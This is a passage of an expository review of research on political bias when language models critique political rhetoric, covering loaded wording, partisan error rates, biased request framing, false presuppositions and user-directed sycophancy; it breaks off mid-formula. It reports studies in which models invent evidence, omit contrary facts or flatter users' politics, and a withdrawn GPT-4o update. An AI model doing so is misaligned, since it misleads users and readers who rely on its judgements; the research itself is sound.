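The nationality result holds up much better. Germani and Spitale asked the models how much they themselves agreed with a text, and the case for Taiwan's independence is equally strong whether or not its author is Chinese. If anything, a Chinese citizen who argues for independence takes a risk, which by Loi's reasoning could be evidence of sincerity. DeepSeek Reasoner instead counted the author's nationality against the text, on the assumption that a Chinese person shares the government's view. Loi argues that expectations about a source should rest on its record and public commitments, not on stereotypes. DeepSeek may have interpreted the question as whether the statement suited its author, but a user who wanted a judgement of the text would still have been misled.

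Loi's own result holds for a similar reason, because the text contained the reasoning that GPT-6 Sol had to rate. He proposes judging separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. At least one of the model's written evaluations expressed doubt that the national-security argument came from CODEPINK. That doubt was fair, but it was no reason to call the argument weaker.

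Models don't seem to have a settled rule for judging unexpected views from politicians. In an earlier, exploratory set of conversations, Loi tested Claude Sonnet 4 on Germany's constitutional limit on public debt. The score for an argument to reform the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for strict budgets, because his change of mind seemed significant. The score for an argument to keep the limit fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat leader, because the argument seemed inconsistent with her party's position.

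*Poli-Bias* holds up in part. A model that knows which country invaded the other has some reason to find the reverse implausible, and Abboud and colleagues think this explains many of the one-sided rejections. When they told the models to assume that the stated facts were accurate, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell by 1.1 points. A country's name can also bring in legal history relevant to defending it. But Gemma, Mistral and the two GPT-OSS models rarely rejected a premise, and they still scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher for rival countries than for the controls. Plausibility also doesn't justify describing the same bombing in milder words. The remaining framing difference is modest, averaging about 0.3 on a three-point scale, but it concerns wording, where a country's identity should matter least.

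Even where a speaker's identity is fair evidence, the model may be wrong about the speaker, and the press-freedom ratings suggest that it often is. Its knowledge can also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared their model's reactions to the three Spanish leaders with 48 monthly opinion surveys. The model's rankings of the leaders matched those of left-wing, centrist and right-wing respondents in every survey up to June 2024, its stated knowledge cutoff, but from 2025 the match weakened among right-wing respondents.

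To judge the agency's sentence about compulsory redundancies, it is most useful to know what the agency did the last time it promised to support its staff. A user who supplies that record can see what the model's suspicion is based on. If the model is given only the agency's name, it fills in the history from its training, and the user can't tell whether it is drawing on the agency's own record or on the reputation of its minister's party.

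## Are left-wing and right-wing rhetoric judged by the same standard?

A speaker's wording often shows which side they are on, so removing their name doesn't guarantee a fair verdict. In German politics, "economic refugee" is used mostly by the right and "person seeking protection" by the left, though both can describe the same people. A critic could treat every named party alike and still judge one side's vocabulary more harshly.

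A critic judges left and right by the same standard if it is as likely to catch a rhetorical device when the left uses it as when the right does, and as likely to raise a false alarm about either. The number of flags each side gets, which people often use as a check, doesn't show whether this is true, because one side may use the device more. Suppose that 40 of party A's 100 statements contain loaded language and 20 of party B's 100 do. A critic that catches 80% of the loaded statements and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, whichever party made them, would flag 38 of party A's statements and 24 of party B's.

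| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with loaded language | 40 | 20 |
| Caught | 32 | 16 |
| Clean statements wrongly flagged | 6 | 8 |
| Total flags | 38 | 24 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 67% |

Party A gets 38 flags, far more than Party B, because it uses more loaded language. To give B 38 flags too, while still catching 16 of its loaded statements, the critic would have to flag 22 of B's 80 clean statements, a false-alarm rate of about 28%. It would then be judging the two parties by different standards, even though their counts matched.

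Party B could also reasonably complain, since a third of the flags against it are wrong, compared with a sixth of those against A. This gap comes from the parties' different base rates, and a critic can't remove it while keeping its error rates the same for both. Error rates are the better test of a common standard because they compare how the critic treats similar statements. But measuring them requires reference labels, and the labellers may favour a side themselves.

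### Changing one political word

*PolBiX*, the German study in which judgemental wording changed models' verdicts on factual claims, compares each claim with a reworded version. The researchers collected pairs of words that name the same thing with different connotations. They took some from theses, articles and Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o mini generate the rest. They then found real claims containing one word of a pair and swapped in the other. Annotators discarded swaps that changed the facts, leaving 930 of 3,677 pairs of claims.

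One swap replaces *Entlassung* (dismissal) with *Freisetzung* (roughly, "release"), almost the same euphemism as in the agency's statement on job cuts. Another replaces "climate crisis" with *Klimahysterie* ("climate hysteria"). Five annotators judged whether each new word was more left-wing or right-wing than the old one, and whether either word openly expressed a judgement. They marked *Freisetzung* as a shift to the economic right and *Klimahysterie* as a shift to the right, but found an open judgement only in the second swap.

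Six models, all now old, judged each version of a claim true or false. One prompt only asked the question, and a second also told the model to judge objectively and leave political interpretation aside. *PolBiX* then estimates the effects of judgemental words and political direction separately, controlling for the model's rating of the original claim.

A judgemental replacement made every model more likely to answer "false", cutting the odds of "true" by 46% to 87%, depending on the model and prompt. For GPT-4o mini with the plain prompt, a claim's chance of being called true would fall from 76% to about 57%. Political direction had no such consistent effect. The next table shows which side's wording each model was significantly more likely to call true.

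| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for objectivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B, DeepSeek R1 | Neither | Neither |
| o4-mini | Left, on social topics | Right, on economic topics |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Left, overall | Right, on economic topics |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Left, overall and on social topics | Too few valid answers |

These six significant results come from 33 overlapping tests, and chance alone would produce about one. Some models therefore probably do lean to one side, but only the overall result for Llama 4 Maverick would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Asking for objectivity didn't help much. The effect of judgemental words grew in two models and shrank in three, and Llama 3.3's significant lean switched sides. Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92% of the prompts that asked for objectivity, which the researchers interpret,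 perhaps too generously, as caution.

Some of the "false" answers may be defensible. The annotation rules treated "puppet government" and "government" as factually equivalent, but calling a government a puppet adds the claim that somebody else controls it, and a model may have answered "false" because of that claim. "False" is harder to defend for a term like "climate hysteria". A critic of rhetoric should notice the charged word but judge the underlying fact separately.

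A model that penalised every judgemental word equally could still call more of one side's claims false. In the published word list, about twice as many judgemental replacements lean right or authoritarian as lean left or libertarian, so on that list such a model would call more of the right's claims false. But the list may not represent how German politicians talk. The researchers warn that GPT-4o mini, which they describe as left-leaning, may have drawn its euphemisms more often from the left and its harsh words more often from the right.

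The annotators' own politics may also have biased the labels. All five scored as libertarian on the Political Compass, an online political quiz, and most as economically left. They also agreed poorly with one another, with an alpha of 0.22 on political direction and 0.50 on whether the replacement word was judgemental. Noisy labels make a real effect harder to detect, especially for direction, so the study can't rule out a modest lean in the models where it found none.

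### Error rates on television news

The clearest error rates by party come from the United States. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to mark which of eight rhetorical features appeared in transcript segments of about 800 words. Three trained research assistants labelled 250 segments, and GPT-4o's labels were compared with their majority vote.

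| Feature | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Democratic views | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Attacks on Republican views | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Support for Republican views | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Support for Democratic views | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Blame for Democrats | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Blame for Republicans | 0.76 | 0.79 |

In all three comparisons, GPT-4o caught more of the rhetoric that helps Republicans than of the rhetoric that helps Democrats. It missed 39% of the attacks on Republican views and 25% of the attacks on Democratic ones. A critic with these error rates would be more lenient towards Democratic-leaning programmes.

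The study doesn't test whether these gaps are larger than chance would produce. The published rates are consistent with roughly 80 to 90 segments for each kind of attack or support. With so few segments, chance could explain the gap in attacks, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap in support.

The texts may also have differed in how hard they were to judge. Dutta and colleagues found inflammatory language in 34% of segments on Fox News, a conservative channel, and 18% of segments on MSNBC, a liberal one. If attacks on Democrats were blunter, a model could catch more of them while applying the same standard to both parties. *PolBiX* largely avoids this problem by changing only one word of each claim.

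Unequal recall matters when researchers turn the labels into findings. Dutta and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate GPT-4o and labelled 3.5 million segments. They found attacks on Democratic views in 61.6% of Fox segments and attacks on Republican views in 52.5% of MSNBC segments. Multiplying each share by the precision and dividing by the recall gives an estimate of the true share:

Fox: 61.6% × 0.886 / 0.747 ≈ 73%

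MSNBC: 52.5% × 0.833 / 0.611 ≈ 72%

With this correction, the nine-point gap almost disappears. The correction is crude because it assumes that the networks made the same errors as GPT-4o and that the error rates were the same on every channel. Two of the main conclusions still hold: Fox supports Republican views more often than it attacks Democratic ones, and MSNBC attacks more than it supports. But there would be almost no evidence that Fox attacks the other side more than MSNBC does.

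Dutta and colleagues repeated the main analyses with four other models and found the same patterns. A quirk of GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to explain them, but all five models could still miss the same attacks on Republicans.

### Telling left from right

A more basic skill is recognising which way a text leans. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to classify 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The articles were divided equally between the three categories, using labels from AllSides, a site that rates media bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, matching 48% of the labels. The weakest model, Ministral 3, did no better than guessing, which would match 33%.

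The commercial models called far too many articles "centre". A critic with this habit would overlook slant on both sides, so it could be even-handed but still not useful. Llama 3.1 instead tended to place articles further right than AllSides did. Kennedy and colleagues interpret this as a left-wing bias, presumably because a model that places the centre too far left will rate articles as further right than they are.

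The labels are coarse, and Kennedy and colleagues treat them as a practical reference, not as the truth. An article in a conservative magazine may also contain little that readers could identify as conservative. Part of the low score may therefore come from the task itself.

In a second experiment, the models wrote deliberately slanted summaries of 1,000 articles, and Gemini 3 Pro classified the summaries. Gemini recognised 85% of Claude's left-slanted summaries as left but only 61% of its right-slanted ones as right. The figures were 89% and 61% for GPT-5, and 95% and 83% for Grok 4. Gemini put most of the summaries it misjudged in the centre category. The models may have written milder text when asked for a right-wing slant, or Gemini may be worse at detecting a right-wing slant. The second explanation would be a double standard, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two without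 human readers.

Models may also use crude cues to decide whom a text is biased against. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* compares models' labels for news posts on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict with those of its three researchers. Without guidelines, GPT-5 agreed with the researchers at a kappa of only 0.34, and it did better when given definitions of the labels. The models relied heavily on whether the words around each side were positive or negative, and they confused quoted speech with the writer's own position. A model could therefore judge a report to be biased against one side because it quotes the other side's insults at length.

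*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) examines how predictable each party's language is to a model, before the model makes any judgment. It measures this with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Lerner and Yvon tested ten models on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For manifestos in ten of those languages, they ranked five families of parties by perplexity and converted the ranks into points from 0 to 4. If all the families were equally predictable to a model, each would get 2 points.

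| Party family | Points, range across models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The models seem most familiar with the language of large mainstream parties, and the differences between parties don't follow a simple left-right split. Conservative manifestos were more predictable than those of parties to the left of the social democrats. In Portugal, a radical-left party and a far-right one had the least predictable speeches.

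A model might rate an unfamiliar phrase as more loaded than a familiar one that is just as slanted. It would then be harsher on the far right and too lenient on stock phrases such as "difficult choices". This is only a hypothesis, because Lerner and Yvon measured probabilities and did not ask the models for judgements. They did find that models that gave a party's texts lower probability also tended to translate them worse.

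### Two tests of opinion, two answers

Researchers have tested models' own political views far more often than their criticism of political rhetoric. Two 2026 studies of such criticism reached quite different conclusions.

The Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The shares below come from Schorr (2026), *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model version numbers come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

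| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Schorr calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, but Gemini usually gave both sides within an answer, while Grok usually gave one side, which varied with the question. Somebody who asks Grok a single question will therefore get a one-sided answer about three times in four. A critic could likewise be harsh on the left over one topic and on the right over another, and its totals would still look balanced.

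Treating every position as equally arguable doesn't obviously make a model a better judge of political argument. Gemini argued both for and against using the US military to conquer territory for its resources, and no other model argued for conquest. The 30-word limit favours one-sided answers. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini. But the Post asked every question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable.

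*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) summarises the other test, an analysis of just over 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues from the Swedish election. The 77 writing tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue and compared the results with the parties' positions. No party clearly benefited, and most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT produced mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

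OpenAI's model was therefore the most one-sided in one test and stood out for its neutrality in the other. Different versions could explain some of this. According to the full paper, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), the Swedish study used a ChatGPT model from May 2026. The Post's article doesn't specify which version it tested. But Grok 4.3 was in both tests, and it went from one of the more balanced models to the outlier.

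The tests also measured different things. One looked for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments in very short answers, and the other compared longer texts with the positions of real parties. The political middle also differs between countries. Schaul's examples of left-leaning answers include support for single-payer healthcare, but public funding of healthcare is hardly a left-wing demand in Sweden. Saying that a model "leans left" therefore means little without naming the country and the task. Information about the user can also change the measured lean, and neither test gave the models any.

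### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own tests of how their models write about politics. Anthropic's test is automated and uses thousands of prompts, with requests paired from opposing perspectives. One pair, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic*, asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that the law weakens it. Anthropic says the two answers should show equal "depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

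*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* lists published even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all four.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. The company checked 250 prompts with GPT-5 as a second grader, and the two disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment. It probably should, since the user who got the evasion didn't get an argument.

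OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* scores ChatGPT's answers to a representative set of realistic prompts along several axes of bias. Axios reports that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. The evaluation leaves out answers that depend on web search. This matters for criticism of official statements, because a critic often has to look up facts, and its choice of sources could favour one side.

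A model can score well on Anthropic's test and still look one-sided in The Post's, because arguing either side when told to is a separate ability from giving both sides unprompted. The Swedish researchers likewise found that models largely followed an instruction to argue for or against a proposal. But a critic has to judge an argument that somebody else has made, which is a different task from either of these.

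### From opinions to criticism

A model's opinions could plausibly affect its criticism. Readers in Hinterreiter's study were worse at spotting bias in statements that matched their own politics. A model that accepts a speaker's premises might likewise mistake a loaded phrase for a plain description.

The little direct evidence doesn't show a simple link between a model's reported political lean and how it judges rhetoric. Dutta and colleagues had five models rate television segments from liberal to conservative. The models included Grok 4.1 Fast, which other researchers had described as conservative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from a family described as more centrist. Both matched the human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did, though Grok's ratings were more extreme than GPT-4o's in both directions and Gemini's were milder. In *PolBiX*, GPT-4o mini showed no significant political lean when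 judging whether statements were true, despite its reputation for leaning left.

A model's political opinions may differ from its judgements of political text because companies can train it to answer political questions more neutrally without changing how it reads such text. Lerner and Yvon found that models assigned low probability to the same parties' texts before and after the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, which found more positive sentiment towards left-leaning politicians, cautions that fixing bias in one task doesn't guarantee neutrality in others. A neutral or left-leaning score on an opinion test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model criticises both sides equally or is harder on the right.

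None of these studies gave the same models both a test of their political opinions and a matched test of criticism. A matched test could take statements for and against the same policy, add the same rhetorical device to each, and include versions without the device to measure how often models flag it wrongly. For example, a left-wing minister could announce that a tax rise "asks a little more of those with the broadest shoulders", and a right-wing minister could announce that a benefit cut "asks a little more of those able to work". Readers from both sides would first have to agree that the two phrases are equally euphemistic, and they might not, given how poorly the *PolBiX* annotators agreed.

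The test would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a recall of 0.8 for one side and 0.7 for the other, researchers would need about 290 statements containing the device from each side. That would measure the balance of only one model. To find out whether models' opinions predict their criticism, researchers would have to repeat the test on many models with different leanings, because five or six models could reveal only a very strong relationship.

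## Does the wording of the request decide what the model finds?

A matched test of left-wing and right-wing rhetoric would ask the model the same question about every statement, but ordinary users choose their own questions, and many of them already distrust the text. The request "Expose the propaganda in this statement" presupposes that the statement contains some, meaning that it takes this for granted without asserting it. Similarly, "Has the agency stopped misleading its staff?" presupposes that the agency used to mislead them, and both "yes" and "no" accept that.

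A request can also carry one side's vocabulary or demand a conclusion. The examples below concern the agency's statement on job cuts.

| What the request carries | Example | How it could change the critique |
|---|---|---|
| A presupposition | "What is the agency hiding?" | The model looks for something hidden and doesn't consider that there may be nothing |
| Partisan vocabulary | "Analyse this statement about the cull of public servants" | The model treats "cull" as the plain word, so "released" looks like a worse euphemism |
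| A demanded conclusion | "Show that this statement misleads staff" | The model argues for a verdict it hasn't reached by reading the text |

### Changing the terms, the premise or the user

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, built a dataset called POLI-SHIFT to measure how signals like these change the political position a model expresses. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics, such as abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics didn't apply everywhere, which left 23 combinations of topic and country. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and three were closed (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).

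For a baseline, the models answered questions from national election surveys. The researchers then applied three treatments:

- **Terminology.** Two versions of a question used opposing sides' words for the same thing. One asked whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other said "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".
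- **Premises.** The prompts contained claims that favour opposite sides, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration lowers wages.
- **User biography.** A description of the user came before an unchanged survey question. The 2,700 invented profiles varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

The models answered on a five-point scale. For terminology and premises, they also wrote short free-text answers, which three of the ten models scored on the same scale. In a sample of 200 answers, these scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85.

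All three treatments moved the models towards the side that the prompt suggested.

| What differed between the prompts | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.74 |
| Premises | 1.14 |
| User described as liberal or conservative | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |

The biography result covers eight models. The researchers excluded Falcon 3 because of computing costs, and Gemini because it gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, failing more often when the user was conservative. A user's race, gender, age and education had much less effect than a stated ideology.

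The effect of terminology varied by topic, from 0.28 points on immigration to 1.10 on Gaza. Sometimes it changed which side a model's answer favored. The next table shows how often the answers to a matched pair fell on opposite sides of the midpoint.

| Models | Five-point scale | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Not all closed models are steadier, though. On the five-point scale, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini did so in at most 0.9%. All three are their developers' smaller models and ran with reasoning switched off, so the strongest models may behave differently.

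Some reversals may be defensible, because calling an event an "unprovoked invasion" makes a claim about it as well as naming it. Somebody who accepts that claim has more reason to support military aid. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe the result as sensitivity to politically loaded wording, and don't claim that the paired terms mean exactly the same thing. A critic of rhetoric should notice such a claim in the user's request as well as in the official's statement.

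### What the premise result measures

The larger figure for premises is harder to interpret. On the five-point scale, the models rated how far they agreed with separate statements such as these:

- Immigrants to the US pay more in tax than they get back in benefits.
- Immigration lowers wages and costs American workers their jobs.

Both statements could be true, so a model could agree with each and score both 4. The study reverses the scale for the statement against immigration, so that 4 becomes a 2. The model then appears to have moved by two points, although it has only accepted two compatible claims.

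The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with "pro" statements and 2.47 with "anti" statements. Reversing 2.47 gives 3.53, and the difference between 4.29 and 3.53 is the reported shift of 0.76 on this scale. A model with completely fixed views would produce the same shift if it agreed strongly with one side's claims and disagreed mildly with the other's. In a fifth of the topic-country combinations, the open-weight models agreed on average with both sides' statements, and these cases account for 38% of the shift.

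In the free-text format, the question contained the premise, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that simply explains how has accepted the premise. The published averages imply that open-weight models shifted by about 1.7 points in this format, more than twice as much as on the five-point scale.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a model's policy views. But agreement with the premise is what matters for predicting how a model will respond to "How does this statement mislead staff?" That question has the same form, and a model may explain how the statement misleads staff without ever assessing whether it does.

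### Questions that assume something false

Models often accept a false presupposition even when they have the correct information. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models from 2024 about German parties' positions. One question was whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which it did not. GPT-4o accepted such falsehoods in 41.4% of its answers, rejected them in 38.1%, and gave unclear answers in the rest.

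The researchers also asked directly what each party's position was. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a claim correctly, it rejected the false version in all three of its replies only 53% of the time. It rejected falsehoods about the far-right AfD more readily, even when its knowledge was weak, so whether a model accepts an accusation may depend on who is accused.

Newer models that reason before answering do only somewhat better. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, asking about each at five levels of presupposition. The invented requests below apply the same levels to a press statement.

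| Level | Request |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Is this statement misleading?" |
| Mild | "I suspect this statement is misleading. Is it?" |
| Unequivocal | "What evidence shows that this statement is misleading?" |
| Writing request | "Write an article showing that this statement is misleading" |
| Writing demand | "Write an article proving that this statement is misleading, and cite authorities" |

With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false claims, depending on the model. At the strongest level, they failed to challenge 37 to 70%. "Expose the propaganda in this statement" is probably closest to the writing request.

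Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two open-weight models had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model's reasoning showed it selecting supportive information, omitting contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article. A critique of political rhetoric written this way would have the same faults as the spin it criticizes.

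Accepting a premise isn't always a failure of judgement. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported premises to school maths problems. Models flagged a premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when it supplied a number they could use to finish the calculation. The paper notes that people normally go along with what a questioner assumes, and that nobody had told the models to check. A model asked to "expose the propaganda" may similarly accept that the text contains propaganda, because it can complete the task by citing any charged phrase.

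*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods for rejecting false presuppositions consistently made models less accurate on questions whose presuppositions were true. The fact-checking step often rejected whatever it couldn't verify. Asked why an agency's statement is evasive, a model that does this might deny that it is, simply because it couldn't confirm what the agency had left out.

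### Telling the model what to conclude

An instruction to argue for one side affects a model much more than the user's opinion does. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave six models prompts that stated a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified". Some prompts also told the model to focus on reasons that supported or challenged the belief. Every prompt ended with a yes-or-no question.

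If the instruction had no effect, answers would match it half the time, because every request for support had a counterpart asking for a challenge. They matched it 63 to 84% of the time, depending on the topic. Without the instruction, answers matched the stated belief 43 to 57% of the time, which is close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro followed the instruction in 84% of cases and went against it in 14%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 59% and went against it in 40%.

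The models followed the instruction 75% of the time even on a settled question, whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Some justified a "no" by bringing in spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the rule doesn't hold. A critic could stretch the definition of spin in the same way to cover a plain sentence. Part of the result may come from ambiguous prompts, though, because a model told to focus on one side could reasonably treat the final yes or no as part of the exercise.

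A request can also push a model toward finding a problem by not offering a harmless option. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, had four models classify 80 neutral texts written in an ironic style. When the only labels were toxicity, group discrimination and suspected misinformation, the models wrongly flagged 83.6% of the texts. Adding a "benign" label reduced this to 60.2%, so the missing option caused a substantial share of the false alarms, but most persisted after it was added.

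Researchers' prompts can push a model both towards and away from finding propaganda. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025), the prompt tells the model that it specialises in identifying propaganda techniques, then asks for "any of the 14 propaganda techniques used in the text". "Any" allows for none, and the prompt also warns against wrong identifications, but the role and the list suggest that there will be something to find.

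Asking a model to check for a fault is safer than telling it the fault is there, according to Brown, Pahwa and colleagues in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026). They tested models that judge whether another AI system has completed a task, and gave the judges tools to inspect the work. A false note reporting an expert's verdict led the judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model reported far more errors when a note asserted that a type of error was present than when a note asked it to check. False accusations also did more damage than false praise on four of the five datasets.

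This evidence suggests asking a model to "check whether 'released' is a euphemism here" rather than to "explain why 'released' is a euphemism". Citing an outside authority may be riskier still. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kumar and Chopra attributed wrong trivia answers to a "verified source", and seven of eight models abandoned 45 to 88% of their correct answers. Most of the models were swayed less when the same wrong answers came from a user claiming to be an expert. "Fact-checkers have called this statement propaganda" could therefore sway a model more than "I think this is propaganda".

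### A test that nobody seems to have run

These studies measure political stance, factual answers, content labels or verdicts on completed tasks. None of them measures a critique of political rhetoric, and there seems to be no published test of how an accusing request changes one. The design would be fairly simple. Researchers would write a slanted and a neutral version of each of many official statements. The neutral version of the agency's statement might read:

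> The agency will cut 400 jobs by March. Its executive board made the decision on 3 June. Up to 150 of the cuts may be compulsory redundancies.

A model would then receive each version in separate conversations with three requests:

- **Accusing:** "Expose the propaganda in this statement."
- **Open:** "Does this statement use wording that favours the agency, or is it plain? Quote any examples."
- **Defending:** "Show that this statement is fair."

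Readers from different political sides would judge every phrase the model criticised, without knowing which request had produced the criticism. Criticisms they rejected would count as false findings. The researchers would also count the planted devices that the model missed in the slanted versions. Every request would need the same length limit, because a longer critique has more room for false findings. The researchers would run each request several times to measure random variation.

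Suppose the results for 100 statements were:

| Request | Slanted versions with a real device found | Neutral versions with a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing | 95 | 60 |
| Open | 80 | 15 |
| Defending | 40 | 5 |

With the accusing request, the model would detect slant in 15 more slanted statements, but it would also wrongly report slant in 45 more neutral ones. False alarms matter more when slant is rare, so this problem would be worse in ordinary use. If one statement in ten were slanted, about 15% of the statements the model criticised would really be slanted under the accusing request, compared with 37% under the open one. But if the accusing request led the model to find more real devices without adding false findings, it would simply be a good instruction to look harder.

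A fourth request could help explain the result: "Expose any propaganda in this statement, or say that there is none." If false findings fell sharply, the presupposition would be their main cause. If they didn't, the word "propaganda" or the hostile tone might be enough to cause them.

### When the user wants an advocate

Some users who ask for the case against a statement knowingly want an advocate, and for them the effect of the wording may not matter. In *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, Kim and Torr (2025) discuss requests such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" They see no problem with a one-sided answer if the user wants one side, but they do if the user is trying to decide whether to keep eating MSG.

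*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out standards for political neutrality developed with experts, draws a similar distinction. Under its standards, a model that argues a position when told to is behaving neutrally, and refusing would be a failure, but the model should correct any false premise in the prompt. "Make the strongest case that this statement is misleading" and "Expose the propaganda in this statement" both tell the model to argue, but the second also assumes that the statement contains propaganda, which may be false.

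Advocacy is harmless when the user treats the result as one side's argument and can check it. A press officer might ask for the most hostile reading of a draft before publishing it. If one criticism is that "released" hides job losses, the officer can look at the word and decide whether to change it. Dismissing a far-fetched criticism takes a minute. Advocacy is also harmless for a student preparing for a debate in which someone else will defend the statement, provided the model invents no evidence.

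Asking a model for the case against a statement stops being harmless when the user or a later reader takes the argument for a finding. A journalist who publishes "AI analysis exposes propaganda in agency statement" is presenting an argument the model was asked to make as if it were the model's conclusion. Counting the charges is just as misleading. If a researcher asks for the case against each of 500 ministry statements, the total doesn't measure how much the ministry spins, because the model may well have found something to say against the plain statements too.

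## Does the model side with the user's politics?

A user can reveal their politics without asking for a particular verdict. Someone might write, "I've voted against this government all my life. Does the agency's statement contain spin?" The question is open, but the first sentence suggests which answer the user would prefer. If the model changes its critique to match that preference, it is being sycophantic.

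A model can learn the user's side in three ways.

| Cue | Example | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | "I'm a conservative" | What a conservative would think of the statement |
| Stated opinion | "I think these job cuts are a disgrace" | Nothing, because the user has said it |
| Memory | Months of earlier chats about union meetings | Both the user's politics and what follows from them |

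Memory is the hardest influence to notice. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT infers details about its users and retains their opinions through its memory and custom instructions, and users may not know that this affects its answers.

### Why training may reward agreement

Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. Raters choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, called the reward. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers with high rewards. If raters like being agreed with, answers that agree with them get higher rewards. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users so much that it became unreliable.

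Raters have a fairly weak preference for answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, graded the answers in three collections of human preferences by how far they agreed with the user. When one answer agreed more than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% of the time in the third.

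Even a weak preference can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In a simplified version of their model, every agreeing answer gets one reward and every disagreeing answer another, with a gap of *g* between them. If the model agreed with the user with probability *p* before training, it will afterwards agree with probability

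*p*′ = *p*·e^(β*g*) / (*p*·e^(β*g*) + 1 − *p*)

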